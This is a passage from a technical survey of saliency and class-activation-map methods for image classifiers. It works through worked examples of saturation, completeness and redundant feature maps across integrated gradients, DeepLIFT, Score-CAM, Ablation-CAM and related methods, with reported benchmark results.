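The cells of L add up to the rise in the logit, apart from numerical error. Only the layers after the feature maps have to run m times, forward and backward, so the method takes fairly little compute at the last layer. The user still has to choose the baseline. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) point out in *RSI-Grad-CAM* that this is harder for feature maps than for images, because it is unclear which activations mean that a feature is absent.

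Integrated Grad-CAM, which Sattarzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2021, fades in the photograph itself. It runs m faded images through the whole network, makes a map similar to Grad-CAM's from each, and averages the maps:

M^c = ∫₀¹ ReLU( Σ_k (Σ_ij ∂y^c(α)/∂A^k_ij) · (A^k(α) − A^k(0)) ) dα

Here A^k(α) is the feature map for the image at point α. The gradient is large early on the path, but the formula multiplies it by activations that are still small because the image is dim. Suppose the activations grow in proportion to α, and one piece of evidence stops affecting the logit at α = 0.3. The heatmap then shows it at 30% of the brightness of evidence that contributes equally but never saturates. Integrated Grad-CAM therefore gives saturated evidence a nonzero value but still understates it.

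RSI-Grad-CAM uses the photograph's own feature maps and changes only their weights:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_l ∂y^c(α_l)/∂A^k_ij · (A^k_ij(α_l) − A^k_ij(α_l−1))

RSI stands for Riemann-Stieltjes integrated, after a type of integral in which the steps can have different sizes. Each gradient is scaled by how much the activation changed on that step, so steps where it doesn't change add nothing. The weights of all feature maps, multiplied by Z, add up to the rise in the logit. The published implementation lacks this property because it keeps only cells whose activation, total increase and integrated gradient are all positive.

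Lucas and colleagues compared the two methods with Grad-CAM on VGG-19, using a black baseline and 12,525 ImageNet photographs. The network had classified every photograph correctly, and each had one labelled object that filled less than half the picture. RSI-Grad-CAM placed more of its brightness inside the object's bounding box than Grad-CAM, both at the last block of layers and at the one before. Integrated Grad-CAM matched it at the last block but did worse one block earlier.

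In one example, VGG-19 classified a set of guitar picks with a probability that rounded to 100%. Grad-CAM's map was too faint to see, while RSI-Grad-CAM showed the whole set at the last block and single picks at the block before. But all the maps were computed from the softmax probability, and Grad-CAM's dark maps occurred when that probability was close to 1. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that removing the softmax also avoids the dark maps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well path averages repair saturation in hidden ReLUs, where switching to the logit does not help.

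### Sampling where the score rises

In the 2020 measurements by Miglani and colleagues, much of an integrated gradients map came from the flat part of the path, and it was mostly noise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* reduces this noise by multiplying each gradient by the slope of the logit along the path:

IDG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y^c/∂x_i (x(α)) · dy^c/dα dα

Where the logit is flat, dy^c/dα is zero, so the gradient gets no weight. Split IG does something similar with a cutoff at 90% of the rise, whereas this method changes the weight gradually.

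The extra factor has a price. *Integrated Decision Gradients* claims completeness for the method, but adding up the formula over all pixels gives

Σ_i IDG_i = ∫₀¹ (dy^c/dα)² dα

This is generally different from the rise in the logit. If the logit rises evenly by 3, for example, the attributions add up to 9. Rescaling the map for display hides a wrong total, but it does not correct the balance between pixels. Take the earlier example in which two cancelling inputs join the saturated pair:

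y = min(1, i1 + i2) + 2·i3 − 2·i4

At (1, 1, 1, 1), integrated gradients assigns 0.5, 0.5, 2 and −2. Integrated decision gradients assigns 1, 1, 2 and −2, so i1 looks half as important as i3 although it contributes only a quarter as much. The method cannot distinguish noise on the flat part from real contributions that cancel there. It also reverses the signs of contributions wherever the logit falls along the path, because a negative slope times a negative gradient is positive. A plot of the logit against α shows whether this is a risk for a given photograph.

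The rise is often short, so evenly spaced steps mostly miss it. The method therefore runs the network forward on N evenly spaced images to trace the logit, then divides M gradient computations among the intervals in proportion to how much the logit rises in each. The recommended setting is N = M = 50. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradients fell between α = 0 and α = 0.2, where the logit climbed from 0 to 7.2. The resulting map looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps.

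The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, three networks and two tests. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels with the highest attributions first, while the deletion test blackens pixels in the same order. Both measure the area under the curve of the network's score as the pixels change, so a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On ResNet-101, integrated gradients scored 0.498 on insertion and 0.181 on deletion, Split IG scored 0.535 and 0.148, and integrated decision gradients scored 0.592 and 0.108. Integrated decision gradients also did best in all the other combinations of network and test.

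A separate comparison on ResNet-101 shows how much of the gain comes from the weighting and how much from the placement of the steps.

| Method | Steps | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Even | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | Adaptive | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients | Even | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated decision gradients | Adaptive | 0.586 | 0.110 |

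The weighting raises the insertion score by 0.033, and the adaptive steps raise it by another 0.040. Placing the steps differently should not change a fully computed integral, so the second gain comes from greater numerical accuracy. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the method loses about half of its advantage.

### Random baselines and unnatural images

Every path so far starts from one fixed baseline, which leaves the user with an arbitrary choice. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, replace it with photographs drawn at random from a dataset. For each draw s, the method picks a baseline x'_s and a random point α_s between it and the photograph, adds some smoothing, and computes one gradient. Leaving out the smoothing factor, the weight of feature map k is

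w_k = average over s and over cells of F^k(x − x'_s) · ∂y^c/∂A^k at x'_s + α_s·(x − x'_s)

F^k(x − x'_s) is the feature map that the network produces for the difference between the two images. In a nonlinear network this is not the difference between the two images' feature maps, so the weights need not add up to the rise in the logit. Instead of picking a single baseline, the user has to choose the dataset, the number of draws and the strength of the smoothing.

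Buono and colleagues measured insertion and deletion on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They timed the methods separately on small CIFAR-10 images with VGG-16.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, AlexNet | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Time relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 26 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 19 |

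Deletion scores hardly differed among the three methods on any network. The insertion scores are consistent with the architectures. ResNet-50 ends linearly, so a path average has almost no saturation to correct there. VGG-16 and AlexNet have hidden ReLU layers before the logits, but even on these networks Integrated Grad-CAM gained only 0.01. Expected Grad-CAM's larger gain on VGG-16 may therefore come from the random baselines or the smoothing, not from removing saturation.

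Another objection to path averages is that the images along the path may look unlike any of the training images, so their gradients would describe the network's behaviour on unfamiliar input. Buono and colleagues chose real photographs as baselines partly for this reason, but a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure rather than a natural image.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, tested the objection on a ResNet-50. They compared the activations just before the final layer for 1,000 each of natural images, dimmed copies, and copies with random noise. The dimmed copies, which integrated gradients uses, lay close to the natural images, but the noisy copies, which methods such as SmoothGrad average over, did not. They criticise integrated gradients because its samples are too similar to one another, since each is the same picture at a different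 brightness.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with added noise and altered brightness. The maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients became worse, and they conclude that the network had learned to ignore the changes these methods depend on.

Their own remedy sets about 70% of the pixels to zero at random, computes the gradient, and averages its absolute value over many such images:

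z = average over random deletions of |∂y^c/∂x|

On ResNet-50 this map scored 5.7 times as high as integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad scored 3.0 times as high. But the score was the mutual information between the map and the photograph, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other, so a plain copy of the photograph would score extremely well without explaining anything. Luo and colleagues had found SmoothGrad's samples less natural than those of integrated gradients, yet SmoothGrad scored higher on all eight networks, so the results do not support the idea that natural samples give better maps. Taking the absolute value also discards the difference between evidence for and against the class.

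### DeepLIFT: slopes between two points

DeepLIFT avoids the path altogether. It runs the network once on the photograph and once on a reference input, its term for a baseline, and compares each unit's activation in the two runs. Write Δx for the change in a unit's input and Δy for the change in its output. Where backpropagation would multiply by the local slope, DeepLIFT multiplies by the slope of the straight line between the two points:

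m = Δy / Δx

Shrikumar and colleagues call this number a multiplier. They define it more generally as a contribution divided by the change that caused it, and chain multipliers through the network as backpropagation chains gradients:

m(x_i → z) = Σ_j m(x_i → y_j) · m(y_j → z)

Under the Linear rule, the multiplier of a convolutional or fully connected layer is the weight. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier of a ReLU or a sigmoid is Δy/Δx. If Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead. An input's contribution is its change times the multiplier that reaches it, and the contributions add up to the change in the output.

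The two-input network y = min(1, i1 + i2) shows how this removes the zero. Its hidden unit is h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), and y = 1 − h. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

1. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
2. The ReLU's output h falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The local gradient here would be 0.
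3. The multiplier from each input to the sum is −1, and the multiplier from h to y is −1.
4. The product is (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2, so each input receives 1 · 1/2 = 1/2.

The rule also corrects gradients that are too large. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, gradient times input gave a contribution of 10.1. With a reference of 0, the rule's multiplier is 0.1/10.1, so the contribution is 0.1, which equals the output.

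The Rescale rule still fails on min(i1, i2), built as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). At (1, 3), the ReLU's output is 0 at both the reference and the input, so its multiplier is 0. The first input gets all the credit, as with integrated gradients, although the output depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the influences that raise a unit's input from those that lower it, and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added. Adding i1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if i1 is added before i2 and by 0 if it is added after, for an average of 1/2. Subtracting this from i1's direct contribution of 1 leaves i1 with 1/2, and i2 receives the other 1/2.

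RevealCancel makes no difference for min(1, i1 + i2), because both inputs push the hidden unit in the same direction and the rule treats them as one group.

DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one modified backward pass, far fewer than a path average, but its attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) give the same output for all inputs of zero or more. At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to x1 and x2 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

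The user also has to choose the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used the black background for handwritten digits, and either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA, averaging the results over the copies.

### From contributions to channel weights

LIFT-CAM applies DeepLIFT to feature maps. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, argue that a channel weight should be the feature map's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the logit when it joins the other maps in a random order. Calculating this exactly for 512 maps is impossible in practice, so LIFT-CAM sets the reference activations to zero, runs DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule back to the feature maps, and adds up the contributions in each map:

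α_k = Σ_ij C^k_ij

The weights of all maps add up to the difference between the logit and its value when the feature maps are empty. If the final layers are linear, as in a ResNet, the weights equal the Shapley values. In VGG-16, they approximate the Shapley values.

Jung and Oh tested whether more accurate Shapley values improve the heatmap by estimating them on VGG-16 from 1, 10 and 100 random orders. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured the average drop, the percentage by which the class's probability fell. On PASCAL VOC, the drop improved from 22.93% with one order to 17.53% with ten and 16.71% with a hundred. On ImageNet it barely changed, from 28.16% to 27.54% and 27.48%. Even one order requires running the final layers once for each of the 512 maps, so LIFT-CAM saves a lot of time by using a single backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues report that LIFT-CAM also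 beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet in insertion and deletion.

There is a flaw in how LIFT-CAM uses these weights. The contribution α_k already includes the size of the activations, and the heatmap then multiplies it by the activations again:

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )

The brightness of a region therefore depends on the scale of its feature map, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. If a filter's weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and all the weights leading out of its feature map are divided by 10, every score stays the same. The next table shows this rescaling for two maps of four cells, each with one active cell, in a network with GAP and one linear layer.

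| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the active cell | 4 | 40 |
| Mean of the map | 1 | 10 |
| Weight for the class | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 2 |
| Brightness with CAM (weight × activation) | 8 | 8 |
| Brightness with LIFT-CAM (contribution × activation) | 8 | 80 |

The two maps contribute equally, but LIFT-CAM shows the second ten times as bright. RSI-Grad-CAM has the same problem, since its weights are contributions too. The simplest correction is to add up DeepLIFT's contributions across maps at each cell, Σ_k C^k_ij, without multiplying by the activations a second time. To keep a single weight per map, one can divide α_k by the sum of the map's activations. The older XGrad-CAM divides in a similar way but starts from the local gradient, so it does not fix saturation.

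Relevance-CAM obtains its channel weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares out the class score on the way back as concept relevance propagation did for the button channels. Writing R^k_ij for the share that reaches a cell, the weight is the map's total:

α_k = Σ_ij R^k_ij

The method needs one forward and one backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues explain that it was designed to give reliable maps at early and middle layers, where gradients tend to shatter. In the original tests on ResNet-50, when only the highlighted parts of the image were kept, the class's probability fell less with its shallow-layer maps than with those from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

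Whether Relevance-CAM also removes saturation depends on the propagation rule. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules, without the changes that stabilize the division, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. That product is zero for the two-input network at (1, 1). It is therefore worth testing the chosen rule on this small network before using Relevance-CAM against saturation.

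### Second derivatives

The second derivative measures how the gradient changes, so it seems natural to use it to estimate what the gradient was before it vanished. Cai's ShapleyCAM does this, treating each position in the layer, with all its channels, as one player in a game whose total payoff is the score U. Calculating Shapley values requires the score for every subset of positions, which ShapleyCAM estimates with a second-order Taylor expansion around the actual activations X.

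Let g be the gradient at X, and H the Hessian, which is the table of all second derivatives. X_j holds the activations at position j with zeros elsewhere, and X_S does the same for a group of positions S. Adding position j to the group changes the estimated score by

g·X_j + ½ X_jᵀH X_j − XᵀH X_j + X_SᵀH X_j

In a random order, every other position comes before j half the time, so the average of X_S is ½(X − X_j). Substituting this cancels the second term and half of the third, which leaves

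φ_j = g·X_j − ½ XᵀH X_j

The gradient that ShapleyCAM uses in place of g is therefore

W = g − ½ H X

ShapleyCAM averages W over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the gradient. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, multiplies each activation by the corresponding entry of W.

The expression g − ½HX is a linear estimate of the gradient halfway between X and zero, since moving there changes the activations by −½X. For a quadratic score, this estimate is exact and equals the average gradient over the path from X to zero, so ShapleyCAM-H gives the same attributions as integrated gradients.

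Computing H itself would take far too long, but the method needs only the product HX. One extra backward pass computes this product by differentiating the dot product of g and a fixed copy of X. With ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes and Grad-CAM took 30.

The score of a ReLU network, however, is piecewise linear rather than quadratic, so its second derivative is zero within each piece. For min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1), both g and H are zero, so W is also zero. The second derivative measures curvature only at the point itself and does not reflect a bend further back. ShapleyCAM therefore cannot repair saturation in hidden ReLUs.

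Its correction has to come from somewhere else. At the last feature maps of a network with GAP and one linear layer, every logit is a weighted sum of activations, so its second derivative is zero everywhere. But ShapleyCAM starts from the ReST score, which can be written as

U = y^c + ln p^c = 2y^c − ln Σ_j exp(y^j)

Only the last term, which comes from the softmax, is curved. Write s^j for logit j without its constant term, and s̄ for the average of these values weighted by the probabilities. The correction is then

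−½ H X = ½ Σ_j p^j (s^j − s̄) ∂y^j

With the plain logit as the score, ShapleyCAM would equal Grad-CAM. This also holds for VGG-16, because its fully connected, ReLU and max-pooling layers have no curvature except at the points where they bend.

In the invented cat and dog network from the discussion of softmax, "cat" had a probability of 0.9. The next table adds the correction to the ReST gradient, assuming that the logits have no constant terms. As before, it leaves out the common factor 1/Z.

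| Feature map responds to | Gradient of ReST | Correction | ShapleyCAM weight | Average gradient of ReST along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3.30 | +0.30 | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| Fur | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Long muzzle | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

The correction moves the weights towards the path average and removes the dog's muzzle from the map for "cat". This makes the map more specific to the class but does not restore lost evidence. The correction also shrinks as the network becomes more certain, because it depends on several classes having a noticeable probability. This helps explain why ShapleyCAM's benchmark scores, reported in a later section, are so close to Grad-CAM's. In networks with smooth activation functions, such as EfficientNet, the logit itself is curved at earlier layers, so the correction can have a larger effect.

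SSG-CAM combines second-order gradients with smoothing. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as a response to saturation and to the need to choose a layer by hand. In outline, it replaces the gradient in the channel weight with a smoothed second derivative:

α_k = average over cells of the smoothed ∂²y^c/∂(A^k_ij)²

It then uses differential evolution, a search that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate solutions, to decide which layers to merge. Because of this search, it needs more computation than a method with a fixed number of passes. For a ReLU network, the exact second derivatives of the logit are zero, so smoothing them would still give zero. The method can respond to saturation in such a network only if its score is curved or if it estimates the second derivatives another way, for example from squared gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does.

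### How the remedies divide the credit

The next table compares the methods on the two-input network min(1, i1 + i2). The baseline is zero, and each input stands for a feature map with a single cell, so the values are what the heatmap would show before rescaling. The number of steps on the path is m.

| Method | Passes | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
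| ShapleyCAM with the plain output as score | 1 forward, 2 backward | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4 forward (2^n for n inputs) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 2m forward, m backward | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1/2 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | m forward, m backward | 1/8 and 1/8 | 2/9 and 1/9 |
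| RSI-Grad-CAM | m forward, m backward | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/6 |
| LIFT-CAM | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/6 |

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values all replace the zero attributions with values that sum to 1, the actual output. At (1, 1) they agree because the two inputs are interchangeable, but at (1, 0.5) they divide the total differently.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together. Until the output reaches its limit at α = 2/3, each input contributes in proportion to its size, which gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3. DeepLIFT gives the same shares by applying a multiplier of 2/3 to both inputs. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched fully on. If i1 comes first, it raises the output to 1 and i2 adds nothing. If i2 comes first, it raises the output to 0.5 and i1 adds the other 0.5.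 The averages are 3/4 for i1 and 1/4 for i2.

Removing inputs does not show which division is right. Removing i1 lowers the output by 0.5 and removing i2 leaves it unchanged, whereas both divisions rank i1 first and give i2 some credit. Insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking, so they would give the two maps the same score.

Redundant feature maps give a reason to prefer integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to exact Shapley values. If i1 at (1, 0.5) is split into two equal copies, as in the earlier test of Grad-CAM, the network has three inputs that each add 0.5 to the sum, with the output still limited to 1. By symmetry, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two copies of i1 together receive 2/3, whereas the single input received 3/4. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign 2/3 to i1 both before and after the split. So in a network with hidden ReLU layers, a feature map's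 exact Shapley value depends on how many other maps carry the same evidence, while splitting a map in this way doesn't change its total contribution under integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

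## Weighting feature maps by running the network again

Some CAM methods don't use gradients. They change the image or the feature maps, run the network again, and compute the weights from the new class scores. Vanishing gradients cannot affect these methods, but redundant feature maps can, and each heatmap may require hundreds or thousands of runs.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask on the photograph X:

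1. Run the network on X and save the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and rescale it so that its values run from 0 to 1. Call the result H_k.
3. Multiply the photograph by H_k, which darkens it wherever map k is inactive.
4. Run the network on the masked photograph and subtract the score of a baseline image X_b.
5. Apply a softmax across the channels to get the weights, then add up the weighted maps.

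S_k = y^c(X · H_k) − y^c(X_b)

α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )

Each feature map needs its own pass through the whole network, so one heatmap takes 512 masked passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

The softmax in the last step makes every weight positive. A feature map that is evidence against the class therefore brightens the heatmap wherever it is active, and the final ReLU removes nothing. The softmax also makes the baseline irrelevant, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the weights unchanged.

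Wang and colleagues use logits in their algorithm, but elsewhere in the paper they recommend scores taken after a softmax. With logits, a map whose masked photograph scores 3 points higher than another's gets 20 times the weight. Softmax scores are probabilities, which can differ by at most 1, so no map could get more than 2.72 times the weight of another. The heatmap would then be close to a plain sum of the feature maps, whatever the class.

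Score-CAM scores regions of the photograph, not channels. The network recomputes all its feature maps from the masked photograph, so the score does not depend on what map k contributes. Two channels that are active in the same places get the same weight even if one raises the class score and the other lowers it, as some of VGG-16's button channels do for "remote control".

Rescaling the mask also discards the strength of the activations, but the final sum restores it. The brightness of a region therefore depends on the arbitrary scale of its feature map, as it does with LIFT-CAM.

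Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM with VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They set half of each heatmap's pixels to zero and multiplied the photograph by the result. The probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM, which sets its weights by masking the photograph in a similar way. Score-CAM's gains over Grad-CAM were smaller on insertion (0.386 against 0.357) and deletion (0.077 against 0.089, where lower is better).

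### The "false confidence" example

Wang and colleagues argue for Score-CAM partly with an example in which Grad-CAM's weights seem to be wrong. They masked a photograph with three of its feature maps, whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the target score least. They call this "false confidence" and suggest that averaging the gradients, together with vanishing gradients, may cause it.

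The example does not prove that the weights were wrong. A Grad-CAM weight is a sensitivity, whereas a map's contribution also depends on how strongly and how widely the map is active. Suppose the activations add up to 10 in the first map and 20 in the third. In a network with a linear ending, the first map would contribute 0.35 and the third 0.42, despite the third's lower weight. Grad-CAM accounts for this by multiplying the weights by the activations. A head usually covers few cells, so its map can easily have a high weight but contribute little.

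A masked photograph, such as a head surrounded by darkness, may also score badly because the network was trained on few pictures like it. Liang, Li and Jiang warn in *Generating Self-Attention Activation Maps for Visual Interpretations of Convolutional Neural Networks* that a mask can add misleading information. In one of their examples, a small black mark changed ResNet-50's prediction from "ferret" at 44% to "polecat" at 42%. ResNet-50's confidence was already low for that photograph, so the result may not carry over to confident predictions, but it shows that a score can change for reasons other than lost evidence.

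Masks can also remove too little. Miglani and colleagues found that, on average, VGG-19's logit completed 90% of its rise at about half the photograph's full contrast. A region that the mask dims by half may therefore still provide most of its evidence.

A fairer test of Grad-CAM, which would not require an unnatural photograph, would be to set each feature map to zero in turn inside the network and compare the drop in the logit with the map's weight times its summed activations. A large difference would show that the gradient is a poor measure of the map's contribution.

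### Ablation-CAM

Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) introduced, removes feature maps in this way. It sets one map to zero, runs the remaining layers, and uses the relative drop in the class score as the map's weight:

α_k = (y^c − y^c without map k) / y^c

The method needs one full forward pass, then one run of the later layers for each feature map. Dividing by the logit y^c scales all the weights equally, so it does not change the displayed heatmap if the logit is positive. If the logit is negative, as it may be for an unlikely class, the division reverses the sign of every weight and the final ReLU keeps the wrong regions.

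According to *Cluster-CAM* (2023), Desai and Ramaswamy argue that Ablation-CAM is immune to saturation. This is true when removing a single map reveals its importance. For min(i1, i2) at (1, 3), Ablation-CAM gives each input a weight of 1, although the second has a gradient of zero. But in the saturated network min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1), removing either input alone changes nothing, so both weights are zero and the heatmap is blank, as with Grad-CAM.

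If the network is linear after its last convolutional layer, multiplying w_k^c by the map's mean gives the same drop in the class score as removing the map and running the network again. When this drop is used as the weight, the weight is already the map's contribution to the score, so the heatmap again depends on the scale of the activations.

Desai and Ramaswamy compared Ablation-CAM with Grad-CAM on ImageNet by keeping only the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest. On ResNet-50, with 20% of the pixels kept, the average drop in confidence was 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, with 30% kept, the average drop was 38.9% for Ablation-CAM and 43.4% for Grad-CAM. Weighting feature maps by removing them should help most where hidden ReLUs distort the gradient, and the larger gap on VGG-16 fits this expectation.

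These experiments are also a fairer test of Grad-CAM++, because they kept the same number of pixels for every method. With 30% of the pixels kept on VGG-16, its average drop was 60.0%, much worse than Grad-CAM's. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the better results in the original Grad-CAM++ paper to heatmaps that covered a larger area. On AlexNet, however, Grad-CAM++ still did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

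### What copies do to the weights

As explained earlier, splitting a feature map into copies without changing the network's function should leave their total weight unchanged. Score-CAM fails this test even in a network with a linear ending. Suppose one feature map responds to a cat's head and another to its body, and the photograph gets the same score when masked with either one, so each map has a weight of 1/2. If four identical maps replace the one for the body, all five masked photographs get the same score and each map has a weight of 1/5. The body's total weight rises to 4/5, and the body appears four times as bright as the head if the activations are equally strong.

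Under softmax weighting, m copies of a feature map have the same total weight as a single map whose score is higher by ln m. For four copies, the difference is 1.39 logits. With probabilities as scores, three copies of a map that scores 0 outweigh a single map that scores 1, because 3 is greater than e (about 2.72). Leaving out the softmax does not help, since each copy would then get the full score of the original.

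Ablation-CAM handles copies of a feature map correctly when the final layers are linear, because ablating one of m copies causes 1/m of the original drop. It can lose or overcount the evidence when those layers contain hidden ReLUs. In the next table, one feature map contributes a = 2 to a small network. The last column divides gradient times activation by the output to make it comparable with Ablation-CAM's relative drop.

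| Output | Weight of the single map | Total for 2 copies | Total for 10 copies | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = min(1, a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = ReLU(a − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, one copy is enough to keep the output at its limit, so removing the other has no effect. In the third row, removing either copy lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets full credit for the same output. As the number of copies grows, each removal is a smaller change and the total approaches gradient times activation, so Ablation-CAM more closely reproduces the gradient it was meant to replace.

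### Averaging over groups

Jung and Oh point out that a Shapley value combines many differences, and that Ablation-CAM measures only one of them, the effect of removing a feature map when all the others are present. Its weights therefore need not add up to the change in the output. Score-CAM comes close to measuring the effect of adding a feature to an empty baseline. The table compares the two cases, assuming that each input can be switched on or off separately.

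| Network and inputs | Each input added alone | Each input removed alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| min(i1, i2) at (1, 3) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Adding each input by itself misses evidence that works only in combination with other inputs. Removing one input at a time from the full set also misses evidence if another input can substitute for it. Averaging each input's effect over groups of different sizes detects both kinds of evidence, and the attributions then add up to the output.

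But Shapley values still depend on copies, as the previous section showed, and the shift can be as large as in the Score-CAM example. In min(1, i1 + i2) at (4, 1), either input alone brings the output to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Splitting the first input into four copies that contribute 1 each raises its total to 4/5. Keeping the total at 1/2 would require treating the copies as a single feature.

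Shapley values require a lot of computation even with sampling. Estimating them for VGG-16's 512 maps from 100 random orders takes about 51,200 runs of the final layers.

Testing only some groups of channels is a compromise that takes less computation than averaging over all of them. *FD-CAM* (2022) switches groups of channels on and off and combines the resulting scores with gradient-based weights. If a group contains both inputs of the saturated pair, switching it off shows their joint effect. If the inputs fall into different groups, the drop in score can still be zero.

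### Testing positions instead of channels

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, compute Shapley values for positions in the last feature maps. Each position includes the activations of all channels at that location. For a randomly chosen order, the method adds the positions one by one and records how much each changes the probability of the class:

L_ij = average over sampled orders of [ p^c(S with position ij) − p^c(S) ]

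S contains the positions that come before ij in the order. The method replaces the activations at missing positions with the feature map's average. The averages form the heatmap without channel weights.

Copying a channel therefore does not change the heatmap, provided that the method computes replacement values separately for each channel. All copies are present or absent together, and the network gives the same output for every group of positions as before. Positions can still be redundant with each other. If a cat's ears and tail are each sufficient for the prediction, they share the credit.

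Zheng and colleagues use 10,000 samples by default. For 14×14 feature maps, 10,000 orders would take about two million runs of the final layers per photograph. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, they report an average drop of 28.0%, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The figures for the older methods match those in the Score-CAM paper exactly, so they may come from a different random set of photographs than the 28.0% figure.

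The results for locating objects are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues found that 63.7% of Score-CAM's brightness fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. In what appears to be the same test on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, with 40.1% for Score-CAM and 40.0% for Grad-CAM. They measured 40.5% for Shap-CAM.

Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, test positions much more cheaply, by keeping one at a time. They set all other positions to zero in every channel, run the remaining layers, and record the probability of the class:

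R_ij = p^c(feature maps with only position ij kept)

The method then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. ResNet-50 has 7×7 = 49 positions, so the method needs one full forward pass and 49 short runs, which the computer can process together. It also works in deployment software that does not compute gradients.

At the last feature maps of a network with a linear ending, the logit for a single position is

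y^c = b^c + (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij

The sum equals the value of the original class activation map (CAM) at that position, so Recipro-CAM would show the same pattern as CAM if it used the logit. Because it uses the probability, its map also depends on the scores of the other classes. Rescaling the map hides which value was zero, so the darkest region may still contain evidence for the class, and a moderately bright one may contain none.

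In a network with hidden ReLUs, Recipro-CAM handles a saturated pair well if the two pieces of evidence are in different positions, because each one raises the score by itself. It misses evidence that raises the score only in combination, such as two parts of an object that the network must detect together. Activity in only one cell is also an unusual input for the later layers.

Byun and Lee report the results as ADCC, a score that combines the average drop with two measures that reward stable and compact heatmaps.

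| Method | ResNet-50: average drop (lower is better) | ResNet-50: ADCC (higher is better) | VGG-16: average drop | VGG-16: ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 33.0% | 75.3 | 66.4% | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6% | 78.1 | 26.1% | 81.7 |
| Recipro-CAM | 15.7% | 80.8 | 21.5% | 80.3 |

On ResNet-50, Recipro-CAM beats Score-CAM on the combined score because its heatmaps are more compact, although its average drop is nearly twice as large. On VGG-16, both rankings are reversed.

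### Fusion-CAM and other hybrids

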